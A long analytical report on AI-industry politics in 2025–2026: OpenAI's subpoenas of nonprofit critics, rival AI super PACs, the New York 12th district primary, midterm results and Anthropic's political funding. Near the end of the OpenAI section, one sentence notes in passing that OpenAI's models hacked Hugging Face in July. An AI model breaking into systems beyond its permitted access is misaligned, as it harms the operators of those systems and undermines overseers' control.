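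None of this proves that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. Johnston wondered whether the company wanted to find out whom it needed to buy off, or to overwhelm his group with paperwork in the weeks before the attorneys general decided. Timothy Lee, a journalist who said he had covered such cases for 20 years without seeing a company behave like this, suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That is plausible, since lawyers often begin with broad demands. But whatever the original intention, OpenAI's leadership stood behind the requests once they were public, when Kwon defended the broadest ones instead of disowning them.

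One of the sharpest objections came from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but said OpenAI had plenty of public material to fight him with and should engage constructively on bills such as SB 53. He compared the subpoenas to the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, a mistake he said the company had corrected. The lesson, he wrote, was that OpenAI would lose public trust if it even seemed to be targeting "the little guy". Steven Adler, a former employee who had opposed the restructuring, suspected that almost nobody at OpenAI had known about the subpoenas.

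### Was a competitor behind the critics?

OpenAI was in effect making its own Baptists-and-bootleggers accusation, with the nonprofits as the Baptists and Musk or Meta as the bootlegger. Because OpenAI suspected secret funding, its accusation fit Yandle's cooperative mode. Zeff (2025) noted in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that David Sacks, the White House adviser, also questioned safety advocates' motives that week. But Sacks and OpenAI disagreed about whom the safety movement was a front for. Sacks had accused Anthropic of using safety to its own advantage, whereas Kwon suspected Musk and Meta.

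The commercial half of OpenAI's theory is sound. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) held that Musk's role at xAI was "highly relevant" and his possible financial incentives "directly at issue". Fortune (2026) reported from court filings that Musk had approached Zuckerberg about financing a takeover of OpenAI, though neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed a letter of intent or made a bid. So OpenAI had reason to think that two of its competitors had at least discussed acting together against it.

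OpenAI has not shown that either of them paid for or directed the nonprofits' campaigns. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, had never spoken to it, and had no part in SB 53. Johnston joked that if Musk was funding the Midas Project, he was being very thrifty about it. OpenAI suspected CANI partly because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, told the San Francisco Standard that they had named the company after the street, which used to be Tesla Street.

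The lack of proof is not conclusive, because the groups withheld much of what OpenAI asked for. The Future of Life Institute's statement to Field, for instance, complained about the breadth of the subpoenas but did not discuss its funding. But OpenAI did not depend on the nonprofits for this evidence, because Musk was a party to the case. His lawyers said that he and xAI had already handed over documents about the bid, according to Malay Mail (2025). In November 2026, months after the trial, OpenAI's website still had a page accusing Musk of running a smear campaign and coordinating with Zuckerberg, but the page named no nonprofit as part of either. If the lawsuit had turned up payments to Encode or the Midas Project, OpenAI would have had good reason to mention them there.

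The theory also fits poorly with the safety bills, at least for Meta. OpenAI asked LASST about SB 1047, but Meta had lobbied against that bill, so it is very unlikely to have paid a nonprofit to promote it. Musk is a more plausible funder because he had praised the bill, but Page pointed out that Encode, LASST, the Midas Project and Ekō had all criticised him publicly.

The clearest documented link between a safety advocate and Musk's case was public. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had signed the Not For Private Gain letter, was also Musk's proposed expert witness on AI safety. OpenAI tried to exclude his testimony. The judge allowed him to discuss AI's power, its risks and companies' incentives to pursue AGI despite those risks, but not his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic. Russell's willingness to testify is evidence that an advocate would help OpenAI's competitor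 when their aims coincided, but it doesn't show who funded the seven nonprofits.

Kwon was wrong to infer a hidden connection from a shared goal, because the partners in Yandle's model need no contact. Critics make the same mistake when they infer that a lab supporting a safety bill must be working with the bill's sponsors. The subpoenas are strong evidence against such a partnership between OpenAI and Encode, since OpenAI was demanding Encode's private communications about SB 53 and did not know who funded Encode.

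## Who funded the election campaigns against authors of AI safety bills, and did they work?

In August 2025, the month OpenAI's first subpoenas reached its nonprofit critics, a group of AI investors and executives launched a network of super PACs called Leading the Future. The network began with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act.

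### Leading the Future

Most of the money came from a few people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reports from filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) names other donors, including the investor Ron Conway, the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir.

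The network said it wanted a national approach to AI rules. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes its mission, which is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, as well as the people "who support that agenda".

Leading the Future spends through one super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, which lets the same donors win allies in both parties in Congress. It transferred $10 million to each in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The wider industry spent less evenly, with pro-AI groups putting $18.5 million toward Republicans and $11 million toward Democrats by late October, according to Rouhandeh (2026), *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*.

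It is hard to tell who did the network's work. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an investigation for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. These companies handled everything from making advertisements to consulting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes the investigation. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the FEC in May that this arrangement hid the real suppliers. Leading the Future has said its methods are legal, and the FEC has too few members to act on the complaint.

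The network's model was Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Sledge describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome regulation, and giving money to allies in both parties. CNBC reports that Fairshake spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections. Fairshake took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat that year, and Congress later passed a major bill the industry wanted.

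This method depends on politicians believing that the money decides elections, and a super PAC can encourage that belief cheaply. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that crypto groups spread small sums over many races their candidates were always going to win, which rewards loyalty and raises the win rate. In 2026 a Fairshake spokesman claimed 86 wins in 93 races. White found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. It had spent about half of its $154.5 million backing losers. In Ohio the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

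Meta, which is not among Leading the Future's named donors, built separate super PACs to influence AI policy in Texas and California. It also joined Google in backing another that focuses on California's legislature, according to Michigan Public. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that one Meta-backed group had spent more than $1.2 million on state-level races in Texas by the spring. Spending on state races made sense because state legislatures had written all the safety laws then in force. The money came from Meta itself rather than an executive, but influencing AI policy is too general an aim to show which bills the company wanted to stop.

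### The groups on the other side

Public First launched a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. The network consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs, including Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, helps lead it. Anthropic has funded the nonprofit heavily but did not allow its gift to be spent on elections. Axios reported that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had together given more than $2 million to one of the super PACs, although OpenAI's president was funding Leading the Future.

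The two networks disagree less about policy than their advertisements suggest. CNBC found that both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online. They differ mainly over whether federal law should preempt state laws, and even on that, Carson said overriding state laws would be natural once Washington had a "comprehensive federal approach". Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, denied that his group opposed state laws.

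Two smaller groups wanted to make the industry's money a liability for any candidate who took it. Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, with support from tech workers. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that it has also taken money from teachers' unions. The leaders of the second group, Tomorrow Together, include Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Gage calls both groups populist because they think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Guardrails Alliance would target candidates of both parties in competitive districts.

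### The race in New York's 12th district

Bores, a state assemblyman who once worked for Palantir, entered the race for Congress in October 2025, when the legislature had passed the RAISE Act but Governor Hochul had not yet signed it. He ran in the 12th district, which covers the middle of Manhattan, where the Democratic incumbent, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. The district is so heavily Democratic that the party's June primary would probably decide the seat.

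In one early advertisement, the groups opposing Bores argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". They objected to states making rules at all, much as OpenAI had in opposing SB 1047. The advertisement was unusually direct in telling Manhattan voters what the donors disliked about Bores. In the Illinois primaries that March, AI and crypto groups only occasionally mentioned their industries in their television advertisements and fliers (Fortune, 2026).

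Both networks tried to show that their advertisements were working. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* compares the polls they released in March. Public First's poll put Bores first with 20 percent, a point ahead of Micah Lasher, another assemblyman. Leading the Future's poll put Bores at 11 percent and Lasher at 6, both well behind Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. A third poll, for rival candidate George Conway's campaign, also had Bores at 11 percent. All three polls came from groups or campaigns with a stake in the result. Prediction markets already had Lasher well ahead.

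By March, Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million attacking Bores, about three times what Public First had spent supporting him. By the primary, Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against Bores, but Public First had spent roughly $13 million for him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Sataua later put Public First's spending at about $15 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives a total of $19 million, which includes other super PACs that favour AI safety rules, such as You Can Push Back, which the crypto investor Chris Larsen started. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, making this the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

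Lasher won on 23 June with 39 percent of the vote. Bores came a close second, according to Chenoweth (2026), *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, and Schlossberg was a distant third. In his concession speech, Bores said that some of the most powerful people on the planet had "wanted to make me an example".

Leading the Future could count this as a win, but the winner also supported AI safety laws. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Rogelberg reports that he promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

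The attacks probably did not decide the result. Lasher was the favourite, and his backers included Hochul, his former boss Nadler, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, whose super PAC spent $10 million on him. Bores's supporters also outspent Leading the Future by about two to one. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning.

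Calvin wants politicians to believe that attacks by the AI industry backfire, so he is not a neutral judge. The millions that Public First spent could also explain much of Bores's rise. But Leading the Future did not take credit for his defeat. When Axios asked for comment, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

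### Why attack the author of a law they accepted?

Leading the Future supported the final RAISE Act, and Vlasto cited this support as evidence that the group did not oppose state laws. But the final act was Hochul's lighter version, and CNBC concluded that the group spent about $8 million against Bores largely because he had pushed for a more aggressive one.

The pattern of spending suggests that the donors meant to punish Bores. NOTUS noted that most of the AI money was not directed at the other candidates, among them Lasher, although he had sponsored the same bill and was more likely to win. Donors who simply wanted fewer votes for regulation in Congress should have worried about Lasher too. The donors may instead have thought that Bores, as the bill's main author, would be a more effective opponent than a co-sponsor. White doubted that one "fairly junior congressperson" could have much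 effect on AI law in the next couple of years. She told Michigan Public that a major aim of these super PACs was to send a message to other candidates.

Adam Kovacevich runs the Chamber of Progress, a trade association that opposed SB 53. He told Rogelberg that he saw Leading the Future as warning politicians that it would target anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input, and Public First as promising to support those politicians. He also thought Leading the Future would probably not have existed if Anthropic had not been trying to advance such laws.

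This counts against the weak alliance claim as it applies to the donors. Safety advocates wanted the stronger version of the RAISE Act, and these donors spent millions to punish the politician who had tried to pass it and to keep him out of office. Yandle's bootleggers would have paid to help him.

Andreessen made the accusation against the alleged coalition, and nobody thought he belonged to it, so his donations reveal little about the supposed bootleggers. Brockman is a better test because he helps run a frontier lab, though he and his wife gave the money, not the company. These donors opposed Bores, but some of his support came from Anthropic's executives and staff, so his side of the race does fit the weak claim.

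### How much did the AI groups spend?

The two most widely quoted totals for AI super PAC spending in the 2026 elections are $72.3 million and $79 million. Gage takes the lower figure from Transformer's tracker, which adds up the independent expenditures (money spent for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign) that AI-focused super PACs had reported to the FEC by 6 November. The higher figure comes from Tech Influence Watch, which White runs, and covers AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle.

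The trackers can report very different totals for the same candidate. For Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, Transformer recorded $3.2 million in support from Leading the Future's network. Tech Influence Watch recorded $4.8 million from American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centres. Both trackers' totals cover only federal races, so they exclude Meta's spending on state elections.

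Neither total includes all the money donors gave. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to nonprofits that do not disclose their donors. Some of that money remained unspent, and some paid for work that does not count as spending on a candidate.

Of the $72.3 million spent on the elections, pro-industry groups spent $27.9 million, and safety and populist groups together spent $44.4 million. Leading the Future began with a very large fund, but its opponents outspent the pro-industry groups.

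Sledge found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it on Bores's race. The networks became far more cautious afterwards. By late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left.

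### What happened in November

By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had primaries still to come. Public First had also won every primary it entered except Bores's. Kovacevich pointed out that AI groups mostly support incumbents, who usually win, so these records, like Fairshake's, are weak evidence that the spending worked.

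The general election on 3 November was harder. The table combines the results that Gage and Sataua report for the two networks' candidates in the races that attracted most attention. It leaves out most safe seats.

| Network | Candidates who won | Candidates who lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat, Florida) | Darline Graham (Republican, South Carolina Senate); Aaron Flint (Republican, Montana); Laurie Buckhout (Republican, North Carolina) |
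| Public First | Manny Rutinel (Democrat, Colorado); Brian Poindexter (Democrat, Ohio); Bob Brooks (Democrat, Pennsylvania); Scott Wiener (Democrat, California); Pete Ricketts (Republican, Nebraska Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz (Republican, Texas); Alex Mealer (Republican, Texas); Rhett Marques (Republican, Alabama); Scott Singer (Republican, Florida) |

Gage writes that Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered, but that depends on whether Moskowitz's seat counts as competitive. Sataua includes it among the most competitive races, and Moskowitz won by about five points. Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, spent about $260,000 supporting Moskowitz, a Democrat, while Public First, which favours strict safeguards, spent about $857,000 supporting Singer, his Republican opponent.

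The clearest failure was in South Carolina, where Graham lost to Annie Andrews by 51.1 to 46.7 percent. Andrews used the industry's support for Graham against her, calling her "Data Center Darline". In North Carolina, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $509,000 to help Buckhout win her primary. Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election, and she lost.

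Every candidate the two populist groups opposed lost. Tomorrow Together opposed six candidates and Guardrails Alliance opposed five. Both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so ten candidates lost in all.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's support. He was the other obvious target for anyone who wanted to punish legislators for writing safety laws, but he does not seem to have been attacked as Bores was. Up to the end of June, CNBC names no candidate other than Bores as opposed by the group that opposed him, and Gage does not list Wiener's race among the competitive ones that group entered in the autumn. Wiener's victory therefore shows that a legislator who wrote safety laws could win, but it does not show that he could have survived an $8 million attack.

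### Why the effect of the money is hard to isolate

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. The Senate seat that Graham lost had been Republican since 1964, according to *Final Thoughts on Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation* (vanden Heuvel, 2026). Many Republicans who received no money from AI groups also lost.

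Party alone was enough to guess the results for all thirteen candidates in the table except Ricketts. Public First is the best example, because it backed candidates of both parties and wanted stronger AI safeguards from all of them. Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost. Nine of the ten candidates the populist groups helped to defeat were also Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. His defeat is harder to attribute to the wave, but one race is weak evidence of the effect of money.

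Super PACs also choose which races to enter, so their win rates can overstate or understate their influence. A group that gives to candidates who are sure to win will seem powerful, while one that saves its largest sums for allies in trouble will seem to cause their defeats. Rouhandeh thought the money behind Graham reflected an industry desperate to keep its allies in an increasingly hostile climate. Measuring the money's effect would require comparing Republicans who received it with similar Republicans who did not, accounting for how each district usually votes.

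The money may also have lost its recipients votes. Guardrails Alliance commissioned a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, and about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had helped. The poll served the group's own campaign, and people do not always vote as they tell pollsters they will. But voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and 56 percent of respondents in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

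Even this backlash is hard to separate from the wave. Rouhandeh found that Republicans in Congress were on average much friendlier to data centres than Democrats were, so voters angry about data centres had a reason to vote Democratic whether or not a super PAC was involved.

The campaign against Bores has had mixed results as a warning to other legislators. He lost, and a state legislator thinking about a safety bill may remember the $8 million. But the seat went to a co-sponsor of the same law, and Wiener is going to Congress. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill, criticised AI money during his state Senate campaign and won. Leading the Future says that "2028 will show who actually cares" and that it will keep trying.

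## Did the super PAC against regulation speak for OpenAI?

Much of the press covered the campaign against Bores as a fight between two companies. Fortune (2026) described the sides as those who want widespread regulation, like Anthropic, and those who want more leeway, like OpenAI. The Campaign Legal Center groups AI companies, executives and investors together as "Big AI". OpenAI disputes this account, but if it is accurate, a frontier lab spent about $8 million to punish a legislator for writing a safety law, which would directly contradict the claim that safety advocates and frontier labs are allies.

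### The denial of 1 June

On 1 June, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that the Brockmans supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity. It also said that it did not direct the group or have any view into its operations, and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

That list of what OpenAI had not funded omits nonprofits, which can keep their donors secret. Leading the Future has a nonprofit, Build American AI. On 3 May its executive director, Nathan Leamer, texted a reporter that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes this message and a later one, in which Leamer wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but that they dealt directly with Zac Moffat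 and Josh Vlasto, who run Leading the Future.

Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffat and Vlasto made all the decisions. OpenAI's spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

Leamer ought to know who pays him, but he may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president, as others did. He also said that Leading the Future funds Build American AI, so the Brockmans' money could have reached Build American AI without a direct donation. His messages justify asking OpenAI more questions, but they are weak evidence that the company itself paid.

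### Lehane and Brockman

The evidence linking OpenAI to the super PAC through people is stronger than the evidence linking them through money. According to Transformer, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, was among several people who advised on creating Leading the Future, its two partisan super PACs and Build American AI. People in AI policy circles believe he picked Vlasto to help lead the group, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it when asked. OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed that the organisers had consulted Lehane the year before, but said he was not currently involved. Lehane told WIRED he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way".

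OpenAI's June statement left all of this out. Lehane's role does not strictly contradict the statement, because OpenAI denied only that it directs the group now. But few readers would have guessed that Lehane, who had written to Governor Newsom for OpenAI during the SB 53 debate, had also helped start the super PAC.

Brockman's job also makes it hard to separate his "personal capacity" from the company. In August 2026 The Verge reported that he was now running OpenAI's day-to-day operations, although Altman remained chief executive (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Brockman is entitled to his own politics, but a legislator could reasonably take a $25 million gift from the person running a company as a sign of what that company will want. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher at OpenAI, was glad that the statement gave people something to show congressional staff, which suggests that some in Congress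 had been drawing that conclusion.

### Whose positions did the group take?

In 2025 Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override state AI laws. OpenAI was also asking Congress for an override.

The following year OpenAI changed its position first. After its employees complained about its support for SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would have shielded labs from liability for catastrophes, OpenAI withdrew that support and endorsed SB 315, the one with independent audits. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 soon afterwards, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act despite having spent millions against its sponsor.

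Build American AI may have been following OpenAI's lead when it endorsed SB 315 and the RAISE Act, but the endorsements conceded little, because SB 315 had already passed the legislature and the RAISE Act was already law. Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders had given the group twice as much as the Brockmans, took the opposite position. Another organisation it backs, the American Innovators Network, opposed both bills. Leading the Future could not have spoken for both OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz on those bills. Transformer describes it as caught between them, with friendlier messages about some state laws while it kept funding candidates who opposed strict ones.

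So the super PAC reflected what OpenAI's leaders wanted on preemption fairly well in 2025, but poorly by the summer of 2026.

### What employees did

OpenAI staff had complained to the global affairs team about Leading the Future for weeks before the June statement. One employee told Transformer that staff pressed Lehane at a tense meeting in May to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC. On 1 June Jason Kwon, who had publicly defended the subpoenas to nonprofits, previewed the statement for staff, according to *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages. Jason Wolfe, who researches how to make AI systems behave as intended, welcomed the statement and said he disliked a lot of what he had heard about the super PAC.

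*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that some of OpenAI's staff promised Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, a joint gift of over $200,000 in July. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) says they had already given the money.

People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about another $220,000 directly to three candidates, Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, according to Transformer's analysis of federal filings, cited in Inc. (2026). So some OpenAI staff were helping to fund Bores's campaign while their president's money was funding attacks on him.

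The Brockmans gave about sixty times as much as the two employee totals combined. By the end of June, Guardrails Alliance had raised roughly $742,000 in total, while Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised nearly $76 million.

Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, told Inc. that the donations mattered because the people building the technology know the most about its risks and are worried. Encode has its own quarrel with OpenAI, which had subpoenaed it a year earlier. A few hundred thousand dollars from an unknown number of donors also cannot show what most of the staff think. But employees had little to gain at work by funding opponents of their president, so the donations are good evidence that these donors' concern was sincere.

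### Why Brockman stopped paying

Leading the Future had announced that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February it told The New York Times that the second half would arrive by the end of March. None of it had arrived by the end of June.

Ten days after OpenAI's statement, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He made no public announcement, and the Times broke the story on 30 September.

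In the same message, Brockman said he felt terrible that the group kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become such a distraction for people there. He did not say he had changed his mind about regulation, though in a May interview he had said he disagreed with some of the group's spending. In the longer version that Yildirim quotes, he also wrote that he had been thinking hard about how to "turn the ship". He may have meant limiting the damage to OpenAI or changing the super PAC's direction. The second reading would imply that he thought he could change it.

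Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside the company. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, also think Brockman and Lehane underestimated how angry their own staff would be. Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer and say its reporting helped fuel that anger, so they have some stake in this explanation.

The timing suggests that staff pressure was only part of the reason the second payment wasn't made. The payment was already late at the end of March, well before the tense meeting in May. Staff may have started complaining earlier than anyone has reported, but it is at least as likely that the payment was already delayed for other reasons and their complaints then led to a decision not to make it.

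The money had also become a liability for the people it was supposed to help. In September, about a hundred Democratic campaign workers signed an open letter urging party leaders to refuse donations from Leading the Future. Dayen (2026) reported in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* that even the industry's richest figures were holding back because their spending might hurt candidates more than it helped. Leading the Future received no new donations between July and September, according to Hashim and Irwin. Jay Carney, who works for the investor Ron Conway, said Conway regretted donating at all.

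Altman drew a similar lesson in October. He told Politico that AI companies' spending on midterm candidates was clearly not working, according to ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation of the interview. He did not expect political money to improve the public's opinion of AI, and he thought the industry should deal with the problems that worried people. Altman was judging a strategy that other people had paid for, although *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) presented his remark about the spending as a confession of failure. He also distanced OpenAI from the Silicon Valley investors who were funding Leading the Future to block strict rules.

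Altman objected that the spending had failed, an objection that would apply equally to money spent in favour of regulation. He had not adopted the advocates' views either. In the same interview, he said that OpenAI and Anthropic still differed significantly over regulation, and that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*).

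OpenAI still shares Leading the Future's opposition to moratoriums on building data centres. The super PAC has campaigned against candidates who favour them. Yildirim cites an Axios report that OpenAI is among the backers of the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new group that will work with local politicians from 2027 to prevent such moratoriums.

### Allies, or a divided company?

Brockman and the researchers who gave to Bores all work for OpenAI, so describing the conflict as "the labs against the advocates" depends on an unstated choice about who counts as the lab. If Brockman's gift was OpenAI's because he works there, the researchers' gifts were too, and OpenAI was on both sides of the race in Manhattan. If none of these gifts count as OpenAI's, the remaining evidence is the company's record on bills, which was mixed.

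There is a good case for giving Brockman more weight, because he can help decide what OpenAI lobbies for, while a researcher can only argue. But staff complaints seem to have had some effect, since the June statement, the end of OpenAI's support for SB 3444 and Brockman's message all followed them.

This offers another explanation for OpenAI's support for SB 315. The company may partly have been trying to keep its researchers happy, though critics of the alleged alliance would look for a commercial motive. OpenAI endorsed the bill before its models hacked Hugging Face in July, so that incident cannot have been the reason.

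The donations are of little help in judging the weak alliance claim, for which OpenAI's own positions on bills are better evidence. They matter more to the strong claim, because people inside a frontier lab gave money to safety campaigners and their candidates. But in Yandle's cooperative mode, the bootlegger pays the Baptists because he expects to profit. OpenAI's management did not make these gifts, and the employees who did were opposing a group that OpenAI's president had funded.

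Any employee who owns shares in OpenAI would gain from rules that kept competitors out, as a critic could reply. But Brockman had the same incentive and did not fund the same side.

The employees are therefore mainly evidence of a divided company, but also of an alliance between safety advocates and part of a lab's workforce. Some members of that alliance have worked on both sides. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One, Mikita Balesni, had been a founding member of Apollo Research, where he studied AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Another, Jasmine Wang, had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

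In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the company had previously encouraged its staff to draw on the expertise of independent safety organisations. They said their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The two sides dispute the reasons for the firings, so the firings do not prove that OpenAI was punishing anyone for contact with outsiders. But if the researchers are right about the effect on their colleagues, the company's management can weaken this alliance whenever it chooses.

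## Is Anthropic allied with the safety advocates?

OpenAI's president and its researchers donated to opposite sides in the 2026 elections. At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several employees gave to the same super PAC, and the company gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the same network, Public First. Of the frontier labs, Anthropic therefore seems the most likely to be allied with safety advocates. Four months before the company's first gift, the White House AI adviser David Sacks had already accused it of using fear to shape the law.

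### Sacks's charge and its successors

In October 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay arguing that AI is "more akin to something grown than something made" and that its makers do not fully understand it. Sacks responded on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

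People who share this view think Anthropic spreads fear to get rules that would cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, described the commercial advantage in Earle (2026), *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Earle reported that some members of Congress saw Anthropic's campaign as a disguised power grab.

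Republican attacks continued through 2026. In October, before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). Amodei published another essay calling for federal rules on 30 November. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative National Review, described a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The company's shares soared that day (Nitzberg, 2026, *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*), but this is very weak evidence that investors expect to profit from the rules, because shares rise for many reasons.

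Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry, and compared them to the labels on food and medicine. The thresholds answer the complaint about startups well, since SB 53 exempts nearly all startups from its main duties. The comparison with labels is a weaker defense, because a label most benefits the seller whose product looks best on it, and Anthropic markets itself as the safety-conscious lab.

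Sacks also overstated Anthropic's influence, because legislators and advocacy groups had written the main state bills. But Anthropic had done more than was visible at the time. In December 2026 Amodei described its lobbying at length in a reply to a safety advocate, published in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He wrote that an earlier and stronger Anthropic draft had been one of the inputs to SB 53. After that law passed, he said, Anthropic pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key part in the Illinois law. He had a reason to claim credit, since he was defending Anthropic against the charge that it had gone soft. Even so, his account makes the "principally responsible" charge look less far-fetched for 2026 than for 2025.

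### Forty million dollars, with conditions

Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million for Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm, on 12 February. It said vast resources had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards and few to groups supporting them. Anthropic and the nonprofit both supported transparency rules, export controls on AI chips, and targeted regulation of AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, among other priorities. Both opposed any federal override of state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. Anthropic denied that it stood to benefit, writing that "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less".

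Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. By then it thought transparency was no longer enough, and wanted governments to be able to fine companies, check their safety claims, and slow or block the release of a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophe (Anthropic, 2026).

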